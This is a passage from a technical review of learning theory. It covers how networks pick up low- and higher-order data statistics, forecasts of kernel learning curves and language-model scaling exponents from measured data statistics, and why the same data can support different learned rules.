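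The input data can provide a similar stepping stone. Bardone and Goldt study this with their mixed cumulant model. One class is Gaussian noise. The other differs in its mean, its variance along a direction u, and its higher-order cumulants along a direction v. Values along v cluster around two points, one positive and one negative, but the model rescales them to have the same variance as the noise.

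For each input in the second class, a random number λ determines the displacement along u, and another, ν, determines which of the two clusters along v the input belongs to. The network never sees these latent variables, only the inputs they generate. In a photograph, u might be a broad gradient of brightness and v a small pattern with an edge. If λ and ν are independent, the covariances contain no information about v. But if bright gradients tend to come with edges of one polarity, λ and ν are correlated, and the covariances link u to v.

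Let m_u and m_v be the overlaps of a neuron's weights with the two directions. Early in training, they approximately follow

dm_u/dt = 2a m_u + c m_v
dm_v/dt = c m_u + 4b m_v³

where a and b depend on the strengths of the two signals, and c is zero if the latent variables are independent. (This leaves out a small correction for keeping w at length 1.) With d = 1,000, both overlaps start at about 0.03, so m_v³ is about 0.00003. If c is not zero, m_v also gets a push proportional to m_u, which is about 1,000 times larger than m_v³.

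With a small enough learning rate, the neuron needs at least about d³ examples to find v when the latent variables are independent. When they are positively correlated and the learning rate is well chosen, slightly more than d log² d examples are enough to find both directions. The guarantee for v covers only the half of random starts in which the overlaps m_u and m_v have the same sign. Otherwise, the correlation pushes both towards zero. Wide networks didn't have this problem in the simulations, presumably because some of their neurons always start with matching signs.

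Bardone and Goldt also trained a two-layer network of 512 neurons with d = 128. When the latent variables were independent, the network went through a long plateau and took more than a million steps to start using the higher-order cumulants. When the latent variables were correlated, it took about 10,000 steps, with no plateau.

The network learned from the higher-order cumulants as well as from the trace that v leaves in the covariances. This became clear when it was tested on Gaussian inputs with the same means and covariances as the original data. For about the first 10,000 steps it did equally well on both, but after that it did better on the original data. The pairwise statistics had apparently given some neurons a head start towards v.

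The same network also showed no plateau when trained on CIFAR-10. It moved smoothly from learning means and covariances to learning higher-order statistics. Correlated latent variables could therefore explain why the ResNet18 needed only thousands of photographs rather than billions. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the latent variables of real photographs, and other kinds of structure might also remove the plateau.

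### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, a researcher adds Gaussian noise to real images and has a network predict the noise. The images need no labels, so training a diffusion model tests whether the DSB also appears when there are no classes to tell apart.

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* describes such a test with a U-net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models. The researchers trained it on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Throughout training, they tested it on photographs and on samples from two Gaussians, one that matched only the photographs' mean and one that matched their mean and covariance. At first, the loss was the same on all three sets. Then the loss on the samples that matched only the mean stopped improving. For about the first 1,000 steps, the U-net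 did as well on the photographs as on the samples with matching covariance, and after that it did better on the photographs. The sequence was the same for 100,000 photographs of faces, although the curves were noisier.

Up to step 1,000, the U-net had therefore gained nothing from statistics above order 2. The test can't show whether the network learned order 3 before order 4, because both sets of samples are Gaussian.

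To explain the sequence, the paper analyses a much simpler denoiser with a single weight vector w of length 1:

S(x) = −x − σ(w·x)w

The data come from the mixed cumulant model, this time with a mean of zero and no second class. The analysis compares the data, after the addition of noise, with a standard Gaussian. It expands the likelihood ratio between them in Hermite polynomials, and does the same for a function that combines the loss with the denoiser's non-linearity:

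F(z) = σ″(z) − σ′(z)σ(z) − σ(z) − σ′(z)z

The diffusion information exponent k* is the smallest k for which the k-th coefficient of the likelihood ratio and the (k − 1)-th coefficient of F are both non-zero. This is the lowest order at which the data have structure that the denoiser can respond to. The amount of data needed is slightly more than d for k* = 1, d log² d for k* = 2, and d^(k*−1) log² d for k* > 2.

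Suppose the data differ from noise only along v, and their distribution is symmetric with variance 1 along v. The coefficients of orders 1 and 3 are zero because of the symmetry, and the coefficient of order 2 is zero because the variance is 1. With a suitable σ, k* is 4, and the denoiser needs more than d³ examples. But if σ(z) = −z, then F(z) = z, which has only a first-order coefficient. The denoiser can then respond only to order 2, so it can't find v with any amount of data.

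When the data also have extra variance along u, the denoiser finds u with slightly more than d log² d examples. If the latent variables are independent, finding v still takes at least about d³ examples, so the model learns pairwise statistics long before higher-order ones. If they are positively correlated, finding v takes about as many examples as finding u, again for initializations with matching signs.

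These formulas can be compared with the U-net experiment, where each photograph has 1,024 pixels. Each step used 100 images, so the U-net began to use higher-order statistics after about 100,000 noisy images.

| Formula | Value for d = 1,024 |
|---|---|
| d³ | About 1.1 billion |
| d² | About 1 million |
| d log² d | About 49,000 |

The value d² is included because smoothing the loss, a modification of SGD, might reduce the requirement from d^(k*−1) to d^(k*/2). The paper acknowledges that even then, learning would be too slow to explain the U-net. The formula for correlated latent variables gives a number of the right size, but it leaves out an unknown constant. The U-net is also far more complex than the model, and the researchers trained it with a different optimiser, Adam.

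The theory also depends on keeping w at length 1. Without this constraint, the weights of the single-neuron denoiser shrink towards zero for many choices of σ, so it learns nothing about v. This happens even with the σ that would give the best possible denoiser if w equaled v. In simulations without the constraint, wide two-layer ReLU networks found v, but a network with one neuron didn't. Whether a network learns a higher-order statistic can therefore depend on its width and non-linearity as well as on the data.

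### Reused data, learning rates and starting weights

The scaling with the information exponent assumes that SGD sees each example once. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, trained a neuron on the target z³ − 3z with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. With a new batch at every step, the neuron learned nothing in the time they tested. When they reused the same batch, it had an appreciable overlap with v after two steps.

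*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with a neuron that starts at w = 0 and takes two steps on a single example. The first step makes w proportional to yx. On the second step, w·x is proportional to y, so the slope σ′(w·x) also depends on y. The second update is proportional to yσ′(w·x)x, which can contain y², y³ and higher powers. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y × z is zero but the average of y³ × z is 324, so y³ reveals the hidden direction at order 1 even though y doesn't.

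The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the answers can give. It is at most 2 for every polynomial, and Lee and colleagues prove that a version of SGD that reuses data can learn any polynomial of a single direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. For z⁴ − 6z² + 3, this reduces the number of examples needed from about d³ to about d. Because this function is the same for z and −z, no transformation of the answer is correlated with z, and a fixed number of steps is still not enough. These results disproved Abbe and colleagues' 2023 conjecture that reusing data could reduce the exponent no further than half the leap.

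The gain depends on the learning rate. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that if the first of the two steps is small, the non-linear terms in y are too weak to matter and the requirement returns to that of one-pass SGD. It also shows that training the two layers with different learning rates can produce such terms without reusing data.

Reusing examples helps less in two-class tasks. If y is always +1 or −1, then y² is 1 and y³ is y, so every function of y has the form a + by, and transforming the labels can't lower the information exponent. This applies to bare parities. The best known result for learning a parity of k unknown inputs still requires about d^(k−1) examples, according to *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024). Reuse can't explain the early results for the ResNet18 either, because 6,400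 photographs are about an eighth of one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set.

The starting weights can matter even more. Abbe and colleagues studied the parity of all d inputs, which is the product x₁x₂…x_d. If every starting weight is +1 or −1, this product is equal to

(w₁w₂…w_d) × (−1)^((d − w·x)/2)

so it depends on x only through w·x, the sum that the neuron already computes. With enough hidden neurons, on the order of d⁴, one step of gradient descent on the output weights is enough for perfect accuracy. With Gaussian starting weights, a ReLU network trained by gradient descent with a little added noise does no better than guessing after any number of steps that is polynomial in d.

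One can detect this difference before training by measuring initial alignment, the largest average correlation between the target and any neuron in the untrained network. Abbe and colleagues use a related measure, gradient alignment, which compares the average starting gradient for the real labels with that for random labels. They prove that, for certain networks and losses, training will fail if the gap between these gradients is exponentially small in d, though a larger gap doesn't guarantee success.

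### Forecasting when an ability appears

In these models, a network can make steady progress while its loss hardly changes. Suppose the target is z³ − 3z, d = 1,000, and m grows at a rate proportional to m², without noise. Halfway through the search, m has only doubled, from 0.032 to 0.063. The loss falls in proportion to m³, so only 0.025% of the total possible reduction has happened. After 90% of the time, m is 0.32 and the loss has fallen by about 3%. The rest of the reduction comes in the last tenth. Someone extrapolating the loss curve from the halfway point would probably conclude that the network had stopped learning.

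Measuring m would show the progress, but that requires knowing v. The experimenter chooses v in an artificial task, but nobody knows which directions or products of inputs a model has to find for an ability such as writing a proof. It's also unclear what d would be. If d is 1,000, mistaking an information exponent of 3 for one of 4 changes the forecast by a factor of 1,000.

A forecast also has to account for what else the model is learning. The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ takes about a billion steps to learn on its own but only about a thousand when it is the top term of a staircase. An ability could therefore appear much earlier if the training data include simpler tasks that use the same parts. One could test this by adding such tasks to a small language model's training data and measuring whether the ability appears sooner.

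These results don't show that sudden gains in language models have the same cause. Simon and colleagues write that each solvable non-linear model captures only part of how networks learn, and that no unified framework exists yet. The theory also assumes that examples are independent. According to *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), the information exponent stops being informative when the learner's own choices affect which data it receives. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the results of its own attempts, is one such setting.

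## Forecasting error curves from measured statistics

A learning curve shows how a model's error on new examples falls as the training set grows. The scaling rules for artificial targets don't provide this curve for real data, because they omit constant factors and assume that the experimenter knows the target. Two recent theories start from quantities measured on real data rather than from smaller training runs. One predicts the whole error curve of a simple learning method on images, and the other predicts how steeply a language model's loss falls as training text increases.

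### From eigenvalues to an error curve

The simple method is kernel ridge regression. It predicts the answer for a new input x from its similarity to the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

Kernel ridge regression predicts the answer for a new input by multiplying its similarity to each training input by a coefficient and adding the results. A function called the kernel measures similarity. The coefficients a₁, …, aₙ solve (K + δI)a = y, where K is the table of similarities between training inputs, y lists the correct answers, and the small constant δ (the ridge) discourages extreme solutions. A very wide network whose weights barely move during training behaves like kernel ridge regression with the neural tangent kernel.

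Such a model learns each eigenfunction of the kernel separately, and researchers already had a formula for the resulting error. Write the target as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients vᵢ, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues. After training on n examples, the model has learned this share of coefficient i:

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

The number κ is the same for all eigenfunctions, and its value makes the sum of all the shares, plus δ/κ, equal to n. The average squared error on new examples is then approximately

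E₀ × (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + noise), with E₀ = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²)

where E₀ is a penalty for overfitting. For example, if λᵢ is 9κ, the model has learned 90% of the coefficient, and 1% of vᵢ² remains in the sum. If λᵢ is κ/9, it has learned only 10%, and 81% remains. More examples lower κ, so the model learns eigenfunctions with ever smaller eigenvalues.

The formula requires the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions for the data. Researchers usually get them by computing the similarities between thousands of images and decomposing the resulting table. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step with a short formula that uses only the covariances of the pixels.

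### The Hermite eigenstructure ansatz

An ansatz is a guess at the form of a solution, which one then checks. This one applies to kernels that don't change when both inputs are rotated together, and it has four steps:

1. Find the principal directions of the data, which are the uncorrelated directions that account for the most variance, and the variance γᵢ along each.
2. Measure each input along these directions and divide by the standard deviation √γᵢ. The resulting coordinates z₁, z₂, … all have variance 1.
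3. Expand the kernel in powers of the dot product x·x′, for inputs of typical length. Call the coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂, …, each multiplied by the factorial of its power.
4. Take as eigenfunctions all products of Hermite polynomials in the coordinates, such as z₁, z₁² − 1 and z₁z₂. The eigenvalue of a product of total degree k is cₖ times one factor of γᵢ for each power of zᵢ.

For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), each extra degree divides the coefficient by σ², where σ is the kernel's width. Suppose the data have variance 1 along the first direction and 0.04 along the second. Leaving out a factor common to all of them, the eigenvalues are:

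| Function | Degree | Eigenvalue for σ = 4 | Eigenvalue for σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| z₁² − 1 | 2 | 0.0039 | 0.00024 |
| z₂ | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.00063 |
| z₁³ − 3z₁ | 3 | 0.00024 | 0.0000038 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 0.00016 | 0.0000098 |

With σ = 4, the model learns the quadratic function of the first coordinate before the linear function of the second, but with σ = 8 it learns the linear function first. For kernels, the ansatz therefore predicts exactly how much more variance the inputs of a higher-degree function need for the model to learn it as early as a lower-degree one.

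The case of a single Gaussian input x with variance 1 shows where the Hermite polynomials come from. If the kernel width σ is large, the kernel's features are 1, x/σ, x²/(√2σ²) and so on, each much smaller than the one before. Each eigenfunction is therefore close to one power of x, minus the parts that lower powers account for. For Gaussian inputs, these are the Hermite polynomials. Karkada and colleagues proved that the ansatz becomes exact for Gaussian data as the kernel gets wider. For evenly spread data, the same subtraction gives different polynomials, so whether the ansatz works for photographs has to be tested.

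### Images that are "Gaussian enough"

Karkada and colleagues compared the formula with eigenvalues and eigenfunctions computed directly from images. They used a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m (the diffusion-generated version of CIFAR-10), a Laplace kernel on the Street View house numbers, and a neural tangent kernel on small ImageNet photographs. The formula matched well in all three cases, although the only image statistics it uses are of order 2 or lower.

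The match depends on how the data are distributed along the main principal directions. In CIFAR-10, the first few coordinates are close to Gaussian. They are less so in the house numbers, less still in MNIST, and not at all in a table of mushroom characteristics. The ansatz got worse in the same order, so it worked best on the most complex data. Karkada and colleagues have no precise measure of how Gaussian the data must be, so someone with a new dataset would have to test whether the ansatz applies.

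The error curve also depends on the coefficients vᵢ, which involve higher-order statistics. When the labels are +1 and −1 and equally common, the average of y times a polynomial is half the difference between the polynomial's averages in the two classes. For a polynomial of degree 3, this includes differences in third-order statistics. The forecast therefore needs only covariances for the images as a whole, but higher-order statistics for the differences between classes.

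Karkada and colleagues estimated the coefficients of 30,000 polynomials from 80,000 labelled images. If the data had been exactly Gaussian, they could have estimated each coefficient by averaging the product of the label y and that polynomial. On real images the polynomials overlap slightly, so this method counts some of the structure twice. They therefore removed the overlaps one polynomial at a time, starting with the lowest degrees.

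The predicted error curves closely followed the measured ones on real two-class tasks, such as telling vehicles from animals or odd house numbers from even ones. For artificial targets on ImageNet images, the theory also predicted how many examples the model needs to bring the squared error down to 0.5, including the constant factors. Treating the images as equally variable in all directions gave very different curves, so the forecast must account for the unequal variances.

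The forecasts fail under some conditions:

- If the Gaussian kernel is too narrow, the features no longer shrink quickly with degree, and the predicted eigenvalues are wrong.
- The Laplace and neural tangent kernels need data that vary in many directions. The measure is the effective dimension, (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², which is 20 for 20 equally strong directions and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. About 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel, but unprocessed CIFAR-5m has only about 9.
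- For these two kernels, Karkada and colleagues therefore made the variances more equal and scaled every image to the same length. When they left out the scaling, the Laplace forecasts for real tasks no longer matched.

Such a forecast doesn't require training a model, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Karkada and colleagues point out that finding all the coefficients from a sample would be as hard as the original learning problem, so they aim only for an estimate good enough to predict training on up to as many examples as they used to make it. However, the coefficients don't depend on the kernel, so measuring them once gives curves for many kernels.

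### The same order in networks that learn features

Kernel models don't learn features, so Karkada and colleagues also tested ReLU networks with two hidden layers, scaled so that the weights change substantially during training. They trained each network to fit a single Hermite polynomial of either Gaussian inputs or CIFAR-5m images, and recorded how long it took to reach a squared error of 0.1.

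The eigenvalue λ from the ansatz predicted the time well, but the relationship differed from that in a kernel model:

| Type of training | Time to learn a polynomial | If λ is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Weights barely move | Proportional to 1/λ | 100 times as long |
| Weights move substantially | Proportional to 1/√λ | 10 times as long |

Feature learning thus kept the order but shortened the delays. The square-root relationship held when they changed the width, depth, learning rate, batch size and covariances, but they only observed it and did not derive it. When they scaled the network so that the weights moved even more, the exponent fell from 0.5 to about 0.4.

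Training each network on one polynomial can't show how learning one term affects learning another. In the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues, learning a low-order term makes a higher-order term much easier to learn. A real label combines thousands of polynomials, so a network might learn some of them far sooner than their eigenvalues suggest. Training a network on a sum of several polynomials and tracking each one separately would test this. For now, the evidence for feature-learning networks concerns the order and timing of learning isolated functions, and the forecasts of complete error curves on real tasks apply only to kernels.

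### Deriving a scaling exponent from text

For language models, the loss usually falls as a power of the number of training tokens P, provided the model is large enough and trains for long enough:

loss(P) − H∞ ∝ P^(−α)

Here H∞ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as training data is added. With α = 0.1, ten times as much text removes 21% of the remaining avoidable loss, and with α = 0.2 it removes 37%. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives α from two properties of the text.

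The first is how much a longer context helps. Let Hₙ be the average uncertainty about the next token for a reader who knows the previous n tokens and makes the best possible use of them. They assume that it approaches its limit as a power of n:

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The second property is how quickly correlations fade with distance. For every pair of tokens a and b, take

C(n) = P(a, with b coming n places later) − P(a)P(b)

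This is a covariance between one-hot coordinates, so it is an order-2 statistic. It also covers the skip-grams that Belrose and colleagues left out. The largest singular value of the table of all these covariances measures the strongest correlation at distance n and falls roughly as n^(−β).

Anyone estimating these covariances from P tokens makes random errors of about 1/√P. A correlation at distance n stands out from the errors only if n^(−β) is larger than that, which gives the longest context that the data can teach a model to use:

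n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Suppose β = 1. A correlation ten times as far away is then ten times weaker. Detecting it requires errors ten times smaller, which takes 100 times as much text. So 100 times as much text gives ten times the usable context.

The last step assumes that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within this context. Its avoidable loss is then mostly due to what lies beyond n*, and is proportional to n* to the power −γ. Substituting the formula for n* gives

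α = γ/(2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained models from scratch on different amounts of each and measured α directly:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted α | 0.325/1.76 = 0.185 | 0.265/1.88 = 0.141 |
| Predicted range (one standard error) | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
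| Measured α, five smallest datasets (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured α, eight smallest datasets (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

According to the predictions, ten times as much text removes 35% of the avoidable loss on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText. The measured exponents agree with this, and γ and β were not adjusted to fit them. On TinyStories, however, the measured exponent falls as larger datasets are included. With all twelve datasets, its interval is 0.149 to 0.175, below the central prediction of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this kind of departure once n* approaches the longest context the model can process.

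The two corpora are also a weak test of the formula's dependence on β, because their values of β are the same within their errors. Setting α to 0.55 times γ would fit both about equally well.

A test with many more data points gives the theory stronger support. Cagnetta and colleagues plotted the loss as a function of P, with a separate curve for each context length n. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing each P by n^(2β) should make all the curves coincide. The curves nearly coincided for models built like GPT-2 on both corpora, and the match was visibly worse for values of β outside the measured range.

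Models built like Llama, Meta's family of language models, were an exception. On TinyStories, their curves coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply an α of 0.25, but the measured loss curve was still compatible with an α of 0.185. The two tests give different values of β for these models, and Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain why.

### How far the text result is a forecast

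Counting token pairs is enough to find β, but counting longer n-grams doesn't work for γ because the counts quickly become too sparse. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated γ from the losses of the model trained on the most data. γ describes how one model's loss falls with context, whereas α describes how loss falls with dataset size, so the method isn't circular. But it requires training a model at the largest dataset size on the curve that the formula is meant to predict.

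There is still good evidence that γ is a property of the text rather than of the model. On TinyStories, transformers of several designs gave consistent values, as did Mamba and infini-gram, which looks up matching passages without a neural network. One could therefore make a true forecast by estimating γ with a method that needs little compute and publishing the predicted α before training the larger models. This would be harder for WikiText, where only the first three context lengths had converged well enough to determine γ.

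The fits also treat H∞ as negligible, since they are straight lines through the logarithm of the loss itself. If H∞ is substantial, both γ and the measured α are too low, so the prediction could still match the measurement even though both exponents are wrong.

Another condition concerns the model. Let δ now stand for the exponent at which the model improves its use of the context already within reach. The full formula is

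α = the smaller of δ and γ/(2β)

so the text alone determines α only if δ is the larger. For GPT-2-style models on TinyStories and contexts of up to 12 tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues found that it was. They expect the opposite for shallow networks, kernel methods and n-gram models, which would need far too much data to learn from long contexts. Nor is γ/(2β) a strict upper limit. On artificial data with a hierarchical structure, convolutional networks can learn faster than this theory allows, because they apply the same operation at every position.

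The experiments are also small by current standards. Most of the models had about 98 million weights. Even with the largest datasets, n* was only a few tens of tokens, while leading models now process contexts of more than 100,000. If β were 1 at all distances, extending n* from 50 tokens to 100,000 would take 4 million times as much text. But β changes with distance even in WikiText, where correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. An exponent measured over a few sentences may therefore not apply to whole books or programs.

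Other theories derive a scaling law from different properties of text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) starts from Zipf's law, that the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k. From this it derives how fast new words appear as a text gets longer, then how fast the text's total entropy grows, and finally the loss curve. The last step doesn't require correlations to fade as a power of distance.

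A simple formula of this type, which Dębowski attributes to Michaud and colleagues, predicts an α of about 0.2 for natural language. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095, so the formula would overstate how much ten times more text reduces the error, giving 37% instead of 20%. In the notation used above, the formula is α = γ, which for TinyStories would give 0.325 instead of the measured value of about 0.18. Accounting for how correlations fade clearly improves the prediction on this corpus. Dębowski also notes that measured exponents vary greatly between studies, and concludes that theoretical derivations probably can't explain all of this variation.

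Power laws in the data may not be necessary for a power-law loss curve. Cagnetta and colleagues cite an experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues in which the training data were random walks on graphs and contained no explicit power law, yet the loss still followed one. If power laws in the data aren't necessary, a power-law loss curve alone is not evidence for any of these explanations, and a theory also has to predict the correct exponent.

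### Predicting word features from co-occurrence counts

The scaling theory reduces each table of token covariances to one number, the strength of its strongest pattern. The patterns themselves can predict which features a simple language model learns. The best-known case is word2vec, which trains an embedding for each word to predict which words occur near each other. As *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* recounts, Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that this amounts to approximating a table of pointwise mutual information:

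PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Like a covariance, it is positive if two words occur together more often than chance and negative if less often. For "dogs bark" in the four-text corpus used earlier to explain bigrams, it is log(1/2 ÷ 3/8) = log(4/3), or about 0.29.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar reasoning to next-token prediction. In its simplified model, every context and every word has its own freely adjustable vector. With the squared loss, training follows the equations that Saxe and colleagues solved for linear networks. The singular values of a table computed from the text therefore predict which patterns the model learns and when.

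Suppose the association table for four words is as follows, with positive numbers for words that occur near each other more often than chance:

| | doctor | nurse | goal | striker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| nurse | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| goal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| striker | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

This table is the sum of two patterns. One, with strength 4, separates the medical words from the football words, and the other, with strength 1, separates "doctor" from "nurse". These are the two strengths used earlier for linear networks, so the model learns the first pattern well before the second. After learning the first but before learning the second, it can tell medicine from football but treats "doctor" and "nurse" as nearly the same word. Nothing in the table distinguishes "goal" from "striker", so the model never learns to tell them apart.

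The order in which the model learns patterns depends on the loss as well as the text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* also describes a weighted version of the squared loss under which the model learns all the patterns at the same time. The exact solution doesn't cover the cross-entropy loss that language models normally use. Co-occurrence counts can predict an embedding model's features in full detail, but only if the model has no layers between the embeddings and the output.

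### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see results of this kind as the beginnings of a mathematical theory they call learning mechanics, which would start from the equations of training and make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. Their practical aims include better tools for designing datasets and a firmer basis for work on AI safety. The group includes Karkada and Turnbull, who worked on the kernel forecasts, so its optimism is partly about its own research.

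Learning mechanics is modelled on physics. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing individual molecules. Similarly, learning mechanics mainly studies aggregate quantities, such as the loss averaged over many examples, rather than individual weights. Simon and colleagues argue that simple laws are most likely to hold for such averages, though they add that most averages don't obey one.

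They describe the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress, but write that no framework can yet robustly predict scaling exponents in advance across realistic settings. Making such predictions is one of ten open problems that they expect the theory to solve within a decade. Another is to find the smallest set of data statistics that determines what a model learns, and establish whether that set changes during training or from one model to another.

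Simon and colleagues also distinguish three levels at which one can study a network. They compare learning mechanics to physics, research on a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place psychology farthest from learning mechanics.

Two models can have nearly the same average loss and still respond to a rare kind of request in completely different ways. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to a reply to such a request, and that one model predicts those tokens 10 bits worse than the other. Their average losses then differ by only 0.00001 bits per token, which is far too little to see on a learning curve.

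## Why the same data can support different learned rules

Two models can have the same training loss but respond in completely different ways to a kind of request that never appears in the training data. This is an example of underdetermination, in which several rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers on some new inputs. A rule here is any function from inputs to outputs that the network could compute.

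More data sometimes removes the ambiguity. A yes-or-no rule for seven binary inputs has 128 answers, one for each combination of inputs. Once the data supplies 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ rules still fit (about 2 × 10¹⁹), and each further answer halves that number. But more data doesn't help if the process that generates the training examples never produces the combinations on which the rules differ.

### When colour and shape always agree

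Suppose every training picture shows either a red square, labelled +1, or a blue circle, labelled −1, and both are equally common. Let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let y be the label. In every training example, c, s and y are equal, so the average of any product of them is 1 if the product has an even number of factors and 0 if it has an odd number. Swapping c and s changes none of these averages, so no statistic of any order shows whether the label depends on colour or on shape.

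| Picture | In the training data | Answer by colour | Answer by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Blue circle | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| Blue square | No | −1 | +1 |
| Red circle | No | +1 | −1 |

Colour and shape affect the pixel statistics differently. The average picture of each class shows the colour clearly, while shapes of varying size and position blur together. Under the distributional simplicity bias, a network would therefore learn colour first. But this bias is an assumption about networks, and even someone who knew every pixel statistic of the training set would need such an assumption to predict how a network would classify a blue square.

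In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks to sort pictures of simple shapes on a black background into three classes, where colour, shape, scale and orientation all agreed with the label. They then tested the networks on pictures where the cues disagreed. A plain feedforward network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer all classified these pictures almost entirely by colour, and ten random starts gave similar results. Of the other cues, which the ResNet20 also used a little, it used scale most and orientation least.

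To explain this ranking, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error:

| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The order matches the ResNet20's order of preference. All four cues were equally reliable, so usefulness can't explain that preference. The cues differ in many ways besides the order of their statistics, so the result supports a preference for simple cues in general rather than for low-order statistics in particular.

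Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on an easy cue that works on the training data but is not what the designer intended, such as the water behind a duck. Shah and colleagues' digits-and-vehicles experiment (2020) was an influential early demonstration. It led researchers to see simplicity bias as a cause of failures on unfamiliar data, though later work has made that view less one-sided. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) varied the strength of the bias in CLIP models, which match images with text. Models with a stronger bias did better on unfamiliar data, while those with a weaker bias were more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input designed to fool a network.

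Their experiments also show that the bias depends on the architecture. They measured the bias as a network's sensitivity to low frequencies divided by its sensitivity to high ones. This ratio was 3.18 for a vision transformer and 1.59 for a 50-layer ResNet. Giving that ResNet a smoother activation function raised its ratio to 2.42.

### How many weight settings implement each rule

One explanation for the bias toward simple rules concerns the network before training. An architecture maps every setting of its weights to a function, and this mapping is called the parameter-function map. Many settings implement the same function. Let P(f) be the share of random settings that implement f.

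Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, estimated P(f) by drawing 100 million random parameter settings of a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs. Simple functions came up repeatedly, whereas the same function would almost never come up twice if all of the about 3 × 10³⁸ yes-or-no functions of seven bits were equally likely. P(f) fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is approximately the number of bits needed to store the function's list of 128 answers in compressed form.

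The exact strength of this bias matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), it offsets this growth, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If P(f) fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions of 100 bits would together be 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as likely as functions of 50 bits.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the starting weights of a tanh network from a wider distribution. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. With a standard deviation of 1, the networks most often found a function simpler than the target. With a standard deviation of 8, they typically found a more complex one and made many more errors on simple targets. The training data and the architecture were the same, so the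 size of the starting weights must have made the difference.

Mingard and colleagues then predicted which functions training would find:

P(f after training) ∝ P(f) × (1 − ε)^m

Here m is the number of training examples and ε is the share of all inputs on which f is wrong. The second factor is the chance that f makes no errors on m random examples. For a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, with 64 training examples, this chance is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.12%. Such a function needs about 850 times as many weight settings as the correct one to be equally likely. When Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity, the formula closely matched what SGD found for three target functions and several sizes of training set. Other optimisers gave broadly similar results. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) had already found that SGD and random sampling lead to roughly the same functions on many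 datasets.

If this account is right, gradient descent does little more than find some setting of the weights that fits the data, so it is more likely to find a rule that more settings produce. Image experiments by Scimeca and colleagues are consistent with this. They took networks that already relied on one cue, shifted the weights at random, and retrained them on images where all cues indicated the same label. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large shifts. As the shifts grew, the other networks increasingly ended up relying on colour too, which suggests that colour rules take up much more of the space of weights. The match isn't perfect, because reliance on shape survived larger shifts than reliance on scale did, even though the ResNet20 relied more on scale.

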